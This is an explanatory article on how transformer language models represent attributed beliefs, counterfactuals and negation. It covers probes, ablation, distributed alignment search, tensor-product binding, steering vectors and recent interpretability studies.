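# How transformer models represent nested beliefs and counterfactuals

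## What does it mean for a transformer to represent a belief?

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, read a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every token that could come next. Many texts describe more than one version of the facts, as when a witness misremembers a street or a historian considers what would have followed had a battle gone the other way. To continue such a text correctly, a model has to keep the versions apart and use the right one. Each version belongs to a frame, meaning a perspective under which a value holds. Reality, a character's belief, a painting and a hypothetical are all frames.

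Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, use a simple case in which a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." Capable models answer blue when asked about Anna's opinion and red when asked about the cup. Both colours must remain available until the question arrives, because the sentence doesn't indicate which one the question will be about. A network could do this by lowering the score of the unwanted colour, or by keeping a ready-made record for each frame (belief and reality). It might also divide the work among several parts, with one storing the colour, another marking whose colour it is, and another fetching it for the question.

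### The false-belief task

Developmental psychologists have used this kind of problem since 1983, when Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task. A child watches a protagonist put an object in one place, sees someone move it while the protagonist is away, and then says where the protagonist will look (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). In the best-known version, the Sally–Anne test of 1985, Sally leaves a marble in her basket and Anne moves it to a box. Of the 27 children in that study without a diagnosis, 23 said Sally would look in the basket. Most children under four choose the box.

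The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne left the marble alone, a child who ignored Sally's belief and reported the marble's location would also be right.

Language models pass many such tasks, but researchers disagree about what a pass means. Keller and Eisenmann report that Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on forty newly written tasks, so that the model could not rely on wording from its training data, and found that it performed about as well as six-year-olds. Tomer Ullman took a task in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would believe the bag contained chocolate. A later analysis attributed many of these errors to poor knowledge of the physical world, because many disappeared once the text stated that a person can see through a transparent bag. Newer models do better, but their answers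 are still hard to interpret because very different computations can produce the same answer, whether right or wrong.

A model can appear to represent a belief when it is only using a shortcut. Steele and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model a harder task, in which one character thinks about another's belief. The model scored 0.94 when the prompt mentioned only one colour, which it could copy. When the prompt mentioned two colours, it scored 0.28, below the 0.50 expected from guessing between them, because it tended to give the true colour. The cup sentence mentions two colours so that a model can't answer by copying the only one.

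### Two senses of "belief"

Anna's belief is something the model attributes to a character. Researchers also use "belief" for the model's own uncertainty. The 2024 paper *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* defines a belief state as a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process that produced the data. In the cup sentence, a model can be nearly certain that the next word after "Anna thinks the cup is" is "blue", even though the belief it attributes to Anna is false.

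From here on, "belief" means attributed belief unless otherwise noted. A model can attribute a belief without believing anything itself. Philosophers have proposed criteria for when an internal state counts as a belief, and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the structures they study meet those criteria.

### The parts of a transformer

For each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which the layers communicate, with no processing of its own. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. That leaves room for different layers to write in different subspaces, which are sets of directions in the vector's space.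 Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. The paper reports hints that some components do this, which is one way a model could suppress an unwanted colour.

Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's vector to another's. A head at token i computes a query from its own vector xᵢ and compares it with a key from every token j up to and including i. The better the match, the larger the weight a(i,j). It then adds to the stream at token i

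W_O Σⱼ a(i,j) W_V xⱼ

where the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and in what form it writes the copy down. The query-key match decides where the head looks, and the value-output path decides what it takes from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. At the end of "Anna thinks the cup is", a head could look at the right word and copy the wrong property, or copy colours perfectly well from the wrong clause.

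Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token's vector at a time and so cannot retrieve "blue" from earlier in the sentence. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of the MLP as a memory. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the token's vector and adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response.

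After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, so a researcher can measure how much a given head or MLP raised the score for "blue" or lowered the score for "red".

Much of the work on these models assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space. The classic evidence is that the word vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female step. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the idea, that networks represent all features this way, from a weak version, that they represent some this way. Counterexamples refute the strong version. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a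 circle. Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, but it is hard to falsify. The survey concludes that a claim of linearity makes sense only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a more basic objection, that networks compute non-linear functions and so have no obvious reason to store everything linearly.

### Explicit and distributed representation

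The words "Anna believes the cup is blue" contain information about Anna's belief, and so, in a sense, does any set of vectors from which one could reconstruct those words. People who say that a model represents the belief usually mean more than this. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how several disciplines use the term "representation" and distinguish between a state that carries information, a state that holds it in a usable format, and a state that the system actually uses. In their example, signals from the retina carry the identity of the object in view, but not in a usable format, because the brain has to do a good deal of further work to extract it.

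Neuroscientists often call information explicit if one plausible further stage of processing can extract it. In a transformer, an explicit representation holds information in a form that later parts of the model can read without deriving it again. Anna's belief would be explicit if some vector held "Anna, cup, blue" in this form. A model that instead keeps only the information needed to infer her belief, and infers it when asked, would give the same answer, "blue".

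Wimmer and Perner also used the word "explicit" in 1983. They wrote in their paper's abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page reproduces, that understanding a person's wrong belief requires "explicit representation of the wrongness of this person's belief" relative to one's own knowledge. To meet this requirement, a model must represent how the two colours are related as well as the colours themselves, but it could answer both cup questions without representing that relation.

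"Distributed" has three meanings that are easy to run together:

- Distributed over neurons: many neurons jointly encode one concept, and each neuron takes part in encoding several.
- Distributed over token positions: the vector at "blue" holds the colour, the vector at "Anna" holds the person, and the vector at the end of the question holds what the question is about.
- Distributed over components: several heads and MLPs each do part of the job, and the answer fails if they do not work together.

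None of these follows from another, and none settles whether the code is linear. That question is also separate from how many components the mechanism needs, though evidence that a code is linear or nonlinear is often mistaken for evidence about the number of components. A colour might lie along a clean direction at the token "blue", where a simple classifier could read it, and the model might still need one head to find that token and another to work out that the question concerns Anna. Conversely, a single MLP layer could in principle store a value nonlinearly, on a circle, and read it back without the rest of the network.

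### Probes

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can measure and change every internal quantity of a neural network exactly, which they can't do with weather, brains or economies. A probe uses only measurement. It is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. To look for Anna's belief, a researcher would run the model on many prompts in which Anna's colour varies, record the vector at a chosen layer and token, train the classifier to name the colour, and test it on new prompts.

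High accuracy shows that the information is present in a format the probe can read, but the probe may also have learned the task itself, so Ferrando and colleagues recommend baselines such as training the same probe on shuffled labels. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the researcher may have probed for the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers probed a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for distinguishing black stones from white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for distinguishing the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99%. The model encoded the stones linearly, but relative to the current player rather than by color, an encoding the researchers had not considered at first.

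The larger gap is between a model encoding a property and using it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. In the cup sentences, for example, a linear probe at the colour word distinguished the belief clause from the reality clause with an accuracy of 1.000 across layers 1 to 28. Yet the part of that word's activation that Steele and colleagues found to control the answer did not distinguish the two clauses.

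### Ablation

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something. In ablation, they remove a component's output and record the effect on the answer. They can replace the output with zeros, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. Zeros are the crudest choice because they can push the model into states that never occur in normal operation, and researchers can then learn little from the damage about what the component usually does.

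If removing a head lowers accuracy on questions about Anna, that head matters, but its function is still unknown. It might store the colour, identify Anna, or supply information about the question's grammar. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. A null result is also inconclusive, because later heads can partly compensate for a missing one, by an amount that varies from input to input. Biologists have found a similar problem in zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, while permanent damage to it causes deficits that fade.

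### Interchange interventions and DAS

An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, copies an activation from the model's run on a donor prompt into its run on the original prompt. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researcher checks whether the answer changes as predicted. This method is useful because it tests a specific claim about what the activation represents. If a vector encodes the colour Anna believes the cup to be, replacing it with the vector from a prompt where she believes the cup is red should make the model output "red", not just make its answers less accurate.

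Copying a whole vector also copies everything else in it. Copying single neurons is more selective, but it fails if the concept does not correspond to individual neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this failure with a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network's weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so both hidden neurons mix p with q, and it answers "true" if the two neurons' values sum to more than 1.8.

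Suppose the original input is (0, 1) and the donor input is (1, 1). If the first neuron stood for p, copying its value from the donor should change the answer to "true". The copied value is 0.60, which gives a sum of 1.54, and the answer stays "false". After the rotation is undone, the first coordinate is exactly p, and copying that coordinate gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true". The network is the same in both cases, and only the experimenter's choice of axes differs.

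Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns those axes. The model stays frozen while gradient descent adjusts the rotation until swaps along the new axes change the answer as a proposed algorithm predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accordingly describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. The swap itself is one line:

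h′ = h + RRᵀ(h_donor − h)

Here h is the activation on the original prompt, and h_donor is the activation on the donor prompt. The columns of R are orthonormal (perpendicular to one another and of length 1) and span the subspace under test. Multiplying a vector by RRᵀ keeps only the part that lies in that subspace, so h′ takes its component in the subspace from h_donor and the rest from h. Setting h_donor to zero ablates the subspace.

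A toy version of the cup example shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations had three entries and the search had found a single colour direction, R = (0.6, 0.8, 0)ᵀ. The original prompt, "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is", gives h = (2, 1, 5). The donor prompt, about Ben and a red hat, gives h_donor = (−2, −1, 3).

1. The colour reading for the original prompt is Rᵀh = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which stands for blue. For the donor prompt it is −2, which stands for red.
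2. The readings differ by −4, so the change to make is −4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−2.4, −3.2, 0).
3. Adding this to h gives h′ = (−0.4, −2.2, 5).

The colour reading of h′ is now −2, the value for red. The third entry, which might record that the question is about a cup, is still 5. If the direction carries the colour, the model's answer should now be that Anna thinks the cup is red, and it should not mention Ben or the hat. In real models the subspace is larger (Steele and colleagues learned eight-dimensional subspaces for the colour), and the answer does change from blue to red.

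The full cup sentence needs more care because it already gives red as the true colour. A change from blue to red could mean that the swap imported the donor's colour, or that it turned a question about Anna's belief into one about reality. A donor prompt about the true colour of a green object can distinguish these explanations. The subspace carries a colour if the answer becomes green, but if the answer becomes red, the subspace selects the frame (belief or reality) without changing the colours. Steele and colleagues use this kind of mismatch in their experiments.

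DAS measures success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model answers as the proposed algorithm would. In a task of judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, either both matching or both differing, Geiger and colleagues reached 1.00 with DAS, against 0.73 for the best alignment with sets of neurons. Even with a high score, researchers can be wrong about what the subspace contains. In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" entailing "mammal". A second search split this subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the swaps had controlled the answer even though the subspace did not represent the relation itself. Control over Anna's colour is likewise weaker evidence than it seems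 that the model explicitly records her belief. A flexible enough search may even find what Steele and colleagues call an "expressive fit", a subspace that passes the test without being the model's own mechanism.

A single swap also tests only one place in the model. To show that a model stores a colour in one part and selects it with another, researchers have to alter each part separately, predict which later quantities should change and which should stay the same, and check both predictions.

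## Why is suppressing the false value not enough?

The simplest account of the cup sentence has no selecting part. The model reads both colours into the residual stream and deletes the one it does not need. If d is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction for "red", the deletion is

h′ = h − (h·d)d

The dot product h·d measures how much "red" the activation h contains. The formula subtracts that amount along d and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. This operation is the DAS swap with a single direction and a donor value of zero. Interpretability researchers use it, for example, to remove single concepts from three models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026).

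The formula was used to model the word "not" before transformers existed. *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (Widdows, 2003) applied the idea to search. In an example from *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), someone who wants "suit" but not "lawsuit" keeps only the part of the "suit" vector perpendicular to "lawsuit". This works for a search engine because the user never wants the legal sense back, whereas a reader of the cup sentence may need either colour.

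Suppose a cup is red but Anna thinks it is blue, and a model is asked two separate questions: what colour the cup is, and what colour Anna thinks it is. For both questions, the vector at the last token contains 3 units of "red" and 2 of "blue", in perpendicular directions, and the larger amount decides the answer, so the model outputs "red" both times. Deleting "red" makes it output "blue" both times, which is right about Anna's belief but wrong about the cup. Deleting "blue" leaves both answers as "red". Knowing which colour is false does not help, because the false colour is the right answer to the question about Anna.

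Someone defending deletion could object that the example is too simple. The model might have separate vectors for "blue according to Anna" and "blue in reality", and the question might add information too. The next argument allows for these possibilities.

### The additive-readout argument

Let a positive score mean that the model answers "blue" and a negative score that it answers "red". Suppose the score is a sum:

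score = g(question) + f(Anna's value) + k(real value)

The functions g, f and k can be any functions, including nonlinear ones, as long as the model adds their outputs. We now ask the model both questions under both assignments of the colours.

| Question about | Anna's value | Real value | Right answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | blue | red | blue | g(Anna) + f(blue) + k(red) > 0 |
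| reality | blue | red | red | g(reality) + f(blue) + k(red) < 0 |
| Anna | red | blue | red | g(Anna) + f(red) + k(blue) < 0 |
| reality | red | blue | blue | g(reality) + f(red) + k(blue) > 0 |

Adding the two expressions that must be positive gives

g(Anna) + g(reality) + f(blue) + f(red) + k(blue) + k(red) > 0

Adding the two that must be negative gives the same six terms, but their sum must now be below zero. The same sum can't be both above and below zero, so no choice of g, f and k gives the correct answer to all four questions.

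This argument also applies to deleting a fixed direction d, provided the last vector is the sum of a part for the question, a part for Anna's value and a part for the real value. Deleting d from the sum is the same as deleting it from each part and then adding. The score, which is the difference between the logits for "blue" and "red", is a dot product with the resulting vector, so it is still a sum of three terms. The argument also holds for deleting ten fixed directions or adding a constant vector, which shifts all four scores by the same amount.

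The argument needs both colour assignments, one where Anna believes blue and the cup is red, and one where these are reversed. With only the first, a model can ignore the colours and answer "blue" whenever the question mentions Anna. An additive model can score well even on a balanced test. Adding the prompts in which Anna is right makes eight combinations. The model gets seven of them right if f (Anna's belief) is 3 for blue and −3 for red, k (the real colour) is 1 for blue and −1 for red, g(Anna) is 0 and g(reality) is −3. It fails only on the real colour of a blue cup that Anna thinks is red, where the score is −3 − 3 + 1 = −5. An accuracy of 87.5% is therefore possible without a mechanism for selecting a frame.

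The pattern in the table is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Here the statements are "the question is about reality" and "Anna's value is blue". When the two colours differ, the right answer is blue if exactly one of these statements is true. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) classifies "and" and "or" as additive tasks and exclusive-or as non-additive. Rules that depend on context often have this form. In *Inter-synaptic learning of combination rules in a cortical network model*, for instance, the same stimulus requires different responses in different contexts, and neither the stimulus nor the context alone predicts the response.

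The missing ingredient is a product. Write q = 1 for a question about Anna and q = −1 for one about reality, and let a (Anna's value) and r (the real value) be 1 for blue and −1 for red. Then this rule is always right:

score = (a + r)/2 + q(a − r)/2

Here a is Anna's belief about the cup and r is its real state, each coded as 1 or −1, while q is 1 for a question about her belief and −1 for a question about reality. The correct answer is (a + r)/2 + q(a − r)/2, which equals a when q is 1 and r when q is −1. If Anna is right, a − r is zero and the first term gives the answer to both questions, so the task must give her a false belief to test whether a model uses the question. If she is wrong, a + r is zero and the answer comes entirely from the second term, which multiplies the question by the difference between the values.

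### Where a network can multiply

The product can be part of the stored code, or whatever reads the code can compute it. The same choice arises in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, a study of navigation decisions in which the rewarded direction is the exclusive-or of two cues. The study explains that a linear decoder cannot read that direction from cells that each respond to one cue. A linear decoder can read it from cells that respond to the combination, and a nonlinear decoder could read it from the single-cue cells.

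In artificial networks, a layer that receives two inputs x and z side by side can only add their contributions. A multiplicative layer, in the form that Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, study, computes

f(x, z) = zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b

The first term multiplies every entry of z by every entry of x, with learned weights W. If z holds the question and x holds the colours, this term can supply q(a − r). Gating, in which one signal scales another, is a version of this operation that needs less computation. Attention also scales its inputs this way.

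#### Binding each value to its frame

The model also has to store which value goes with Anna and which with reality. Adding the vectors for "Anna", "blue", "reality" and "red" would lose this information, because the total is the same for both pairings. Zhang and McCoy (2026) make this point with digits in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, noting that a plain sum cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1.

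Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, which date from 1987 and 1990, solve this by multiplying each content vector by a vector for its role. In the cup sentence the contents are colours and the roles are frames:

M = f_blue ⊗ r_Anna + f_red ⊗ r_reality

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, a table of every entry of one vector times every entry of the other. To get Anna's colour back, the reader multiplies M by an "unbinding" vector u_Anna, whose dot product with r_Anna is 1 and with r_reality is 0.

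Let f_blue = (1, 0), f_red = (0, 1), r_Anna = (1, 0) and r_reality = (0.6, 0.8). Then M has the row (1, 0) for blue and the row (0.6, 0.8) for red. The unbinding vector for Anna is (1, −0.75). Multiplying the rows by it gives 1 for blue and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for red. The unbinding vector for reality, (0, 1.25), gives 0 for blue and 1 for red. The recovery is exact even though the two role vectors overlap. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) states that exact recovery requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

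The additive argument still applies to binding alone, because M is the sum of a part for Anna and a part for reality. A reader that processes M the same way for every question would therefore fail on one of the four cases. A reader can get all four right because the question determines which unbinding vector multiplies M.

This scheme is also a clear case of a distributed code. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) points out that, in general, every entry of M helps to encode the content of every role. There is therefore no separate compartment for Anna. Compartments appear only when each role vector has a single nonzero entry.

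Some evidence suggests that language models use such a code for grammar. Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor products to activations at the full stop of sentences like "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as the roles. The fits explained over 60% of the variance in three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B). They then patched activations in a task where the model had to name the subject, using the change predicted by the fit instead of the usual donor run. The results had a correlation above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching.

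That correlation is weaker evidence for binding than it seems. The two prompts differed only in the subject, so the same kind of edit would be possible in a model that had an unrelated vector for every pairing of word and role. An exploratory experiment provides stronger evidence, because the fits generalised to pairings that Zhang and McCoy had left out of training. However, the roles in that experiment were subject and object rather than belief and reality, so the result does not settle how a model stores Anna's colour.

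#### Keeping the values at separate tokens

A transformer need not squeeze both colours into one vector. It can leave "blue" at one token and "red" at another, and let attention choose. Elhage and colleagues write the match between a question vector x_q and an earlier vector x_c as

x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_c

which is a product of the two, of the same kind as zᵀWx. Suppose a question about Anna scores 4 against her colour word and 0 against the real one. After the softmax, the step that turns match scores into weights that add up to 1, the head copies 98% from "blue" and 2% from "red". A question about reality reverses the scores and the weights.

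The match works only if the vector at "blue" carries some mark that ties it to Anna. Attention therefore still requires the binding, but moves it to the individual token.

#### Gated suppression

Suppression can also work if context switches it on and off. Let P be the projection that picks out the part of h that holds real values, and let s be a gate:

h′ = h − s(question)Ph

The gate multiplies Ph by s, which the fixed deletion did not do. Since s is 1 for questions about Anna and 0 for questions about reality, the gate removes the real colour only when the question is about Anna, where that colour would interfere with the answer. A matching gate removes Anna's colour when the question is about reality.

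Suppressing the false value works only if the model already stores real and believed colours in different subspaces. If reality and belief share one direction for "red", a gate that depends only on the question cannot select the right colour to delete. For the same question about Anna, it should remove "red" under one assignment of colours and "blue" under the other. Choosing correctly requires matching each colour to reality or to Anna's belief, which is the problem the model had to solve in the first place.

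Elhage and colleagues noticed components in real transformers that may delete information, including neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. These components could be fixed, clearing space in the residual stream regardless of context, or gated, deleting information only in some cases.

### What a deep network can do after a subtraction

The impossibility result covers additive readouts, but a transformer has many nonlinear steps between an early subtraction and its answer. When the colours differ, the right score is the product qa, which a single MLP layer can compute. For values of 1 and −1, qa equals |q + a| − 1, and two standard neurons, which pass on positive inputs and otherwise output zero, can compute the absolute value. A model could delete "red" everywhere and still answer all four questions if Anna's colour remained recoverable and such neurons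 came afterwards. However, the neurons would select the answer, and the deletion would contribute nothing to that selection.

With enough neurons, stacked layers can approximate any continuous function, so the reason to add dedicated multiplication would be to use fewer parameters. Jayakumar and colleagues measured how many parameters a one-layer MLP needs to learn gating and dot products as the inputs grow longer. The number appeared to grow exponentially, while for a multiplicative model it grew quadratically. The MLP was the better choice for plain sums.

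Deletion may also remove less than it appears to. The method in *LEACE* (2023) edits activations so that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess about a chosen attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the outputs of four image models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the label for a permitted task and the other was to be erased. In all four models, the erased attribute could still be read from the outputs among images with the same task label.

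A toy encoding of the cup's colour shows how this can happen. Suppose one number is 1 for red and −1 for blue in questions about Anna, and the reverse in questions about reality. The number's average over all prompts is zero for both colours, so linear erasure removes nothing. But any part of the model with access to which question is being asked can still recover the colour perfectly.

Later layers can also restore deleted content. Ouro, one of the models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, runs the same layers several times. Removing a single concept's direction during the second pass left all 42 test answers intact, because later passes derived the concept again. Removing a ten-dimensional subspace at the same point left only 6 intact. In ordinary transformers, when researchers delete the heads that copy a name into the answer, backup heads copy it instead, and other heads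 that normally lower that name's score lower it less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several such cases. A model that relied on deletion would have to prevent later layers from restoring what it deleted.

Suppression could still be one part of a mechanism. A model might use attention to retrieve Anna's colour, then lower the score of the real colour to widen the margin.

### When adding a fixed vector fails

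Researchers often try to control a model by adding a constant steering vector s to its activations h, giving h′ = h + λs, where λ sets the strength. They compute s by averaging the differences between activations on paired examples, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigates why this works for some behaviours and not for others. The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, one of which tests whether the model prefers 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other prompts.

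Steering had smaller effects and pushed more prompts the wrong way when the differences within pairs of training activations were less aligned with the average difference. The same happened when the two groups of activations overlapped more along the steering direction. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture many behaviours.

The cup task would be an extreme case of low agreement. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for "answer with Anna's colour" and subtracts activations for the real colour from activations for hers. When Anna believes blue, the difference points from red to blue, and when she believes red, it points from blue to red. Over a balanced set of prompts, the colour differences cancel. A fixed vector could still work if it were added before the multiplication and changed which frame the question selects. This would change q, and the model itself would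 then retrieve the right colour.

Braun's evidence is correlational and comes from one 2023 model, and the thesis lists other possible causes, such as a required steering strength that varies between prompts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) explains many failures differently. The most common type made up 30 to 90% of failures, depending on the family of concepts being steered. In these cases, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction, which the paper attributes to the model not encoding the concept for that prompt. In another 10 to 27% of failures, the activations were highly sensitive to small disturbances, and steering had almost no effect under that condition. A failed steering vector is therefore poor evidence on its own that a concept needs a multiplicative mechanism.

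## What do models do when told that something is not so?

The cup sentence requires a model to keep both colours available. This isn't necessary for "The cup is not red" or the instruction "do not mention red", because each rules out only one colour, and does so throughout. If transformers ever deal with a concept just by suppressing it, they should do so in these cases. The suppression would still have to depend on context, so that the model could describe a red cup elsewhere.

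Negating a statement is a different task from banning a word. "Not" changes what a sentence claims, while a ban only restricts which words a model may write. A model can obey a ban on the word "red" and still treat a cup as red.

### Suppression and construction

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypotheses about how models complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians, without ever explicitly representing "not an amphibian". Under the construction hypothesis, the model first builds a vector for that phrase, which then combines with "animal" to raise the scores of answers such as "dog".

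We can't tell from the model's answer whether it lowered the score of one word or raised the scores of others. Suppose "frog" scores 5 and "dog" scores 4. Lowering "frog" by 3 puts "dog" ahead by 2, and so does raising "dog" by 3. Output probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so lowering "frog" by 3 has the same effect on them as raising every other word by 3. Researchers therefore have to examine the outputs of the model's internal components.

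Whether the model suppresses the negated word or constructs a representation of the negated meaning, it has to combine "not" with the word it negates, because "not" can precede almost anything and the model can't infer the answer from it alone. Earlier interpretability researchers favoured suppression because they had found attention heads that lower the score of whatever word they attend to. Some neuroscientists argue that people construct a representation of the negated meaning.

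### Negating a category

Zhou and colleagues wrote 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair affirmed a property ("an animal that is indeed an amphibian"), and the other negated it. They tested six base models of about 7 billion parameters each, which had no further training to follow instructions, and compared the scores each model gave to two answers, such as "frog" and "dog". The models scored the right answer higher on 91.8 to 96.5% of the affirmative prompts but only 45.2 to 57.6% of the negated ones.

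The models responded to "not", even though their accuracy was near 50%, about what guessing would give. Adding the negation shifted the scores toward the right answer in at least 95% of pairs, but something else outweighed this shift.

Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a chosen layer onward by letting each head attend only to the first token and the current one. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2 to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. The best starting points were layers 17 and 18 of 32. They conclude that these layers contain "shortcut" heads, which promote "frog" because it goes with "amphibian", regardless of the "not". The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy.

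They then traced how Llama and Mistral process the negation itself:

1. Early attention layers copy information about "not" to the negated word. By layer 4, a probe can tell almost perfectly from the vector at "amphibian" whether "not" came before it.
2. Around layer 14 in Llama, attention carries information about the whole phrase to the last token. Disabling attention there sharply lowers accuracy on negated prompts.
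3. Later MLPs, roughly in layers 17 to 25, use this information to raise the scores of suitable answers.

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to examine the middle layers. This method multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final vector, and lists the words it would raise or lower most. When the prompt said "not a gas", attention raised "solid". For "not in Asia" it raised "America", and for places not near the ocean, "inland". The researchers then used another language model to check the lists for related words. It identified words related to "not Y" among the ten most strongly raised words for over 80% of prompts, and words related to Y among the most strongly lowered for over 30%. Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14. The researchers conclude that the models use both mechanisms and rely more on construction.

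The percentage for construction rests on a looser criterion than the one for suppression. A single related word in any of nine layers was enough to count as evidence of either effect. For "not in Asia", a word connected with any other continent could be evidence of construction, but only words connected with Asia could be evidence of suppression. Disabling attention at layer 14 removes both effects at once, so it can't show which one matters more to the answer.

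The evidence from the later MLPs also points to construction, but it is limited. Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few directions that are easier to interpret. When the prompt asked for operating systems that are not open source, one direction raised "Windows" and ".exe". They inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found similar directions for 8.

### Negating a single answer

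Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, negated questions that have one specific answer. For example, they changed "What is the capital of Spain?" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city except Madrid is acceptable. Their benchmark has 105,048 such pairs. They tested eight models and, for each model, counted only the questions it had answered correctly without the negation.

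The models repeated their original answer in 37.4 to 71.1% of these cases. The rate was 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A model could take the "not" in such an odd question for a typo, so some of these repeats may not be failures to process negation. When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although greater confidence should make it easier to exclude. They also gave certain replies to negated questions more often than others. A common reply is useful when it differs from the original answer, but when the two were the same, models were especially likely to repeat the original answer.

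Yoon and colleagues looked for the mechanism mainly in Gemma 3-12B, an instruction-tuned model, using cases where the model had successfully changed its answer. Interchange interventions showed that "not" first affects the words "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and that these and other words affect the last token in layers 22 to 25. The direct route from "not" to the last token had almost no effect.

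At the last token, negation changed the vector in a similar way whatever the question was. The changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean, where 1 would mean the same direction. Subtracting the mean change brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The information that reaches this token therefore seems to be largely a general signal to answer differently, and the later layers have to find the alternative. Three things change in those layers:

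- Heads that retrieve the original answer attend less to words such as "Spain". In one head, this attention fell from 36.3% to 8.6%.
- Other heads attend more to words such as "the capital of", which keeps the answer in the right category.
- Some MLP neurons favour particular alternatives, such as "Paris".

When Yoon and colleagues restored five heads and 256 neurons to their values without negation, the original answer returned in 56.3% of cases, and the scores moved 35.2% of the way back toward it, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen components. So these components affect the answer, but they do not divide neatly into suppressors and promoters. Doubling the effect of negation on the 256 neurons greatly lowered the probability of the original answer and slightly lowered that of the alternative. The neurons supposed to promote "Paris" therefore favoured it mostly by suppressing "Madrid".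 Restoring only what the head in the first bullet took from words like "Spain" moved the scores less than 1% of the way back.

They also used DAS to find two four-dimensional subspaces, one for the category of the answer and one for the preferred answer within that category. Negation left the category largely unchanged but shifted the preference toward the model's default answer, in a similar direction whatever the original answer was. This mechanism does not appear to represent "not Madrid". If the default is Paris, the same shift also pushes the model toward Paris when the question is what is not the capital of France.

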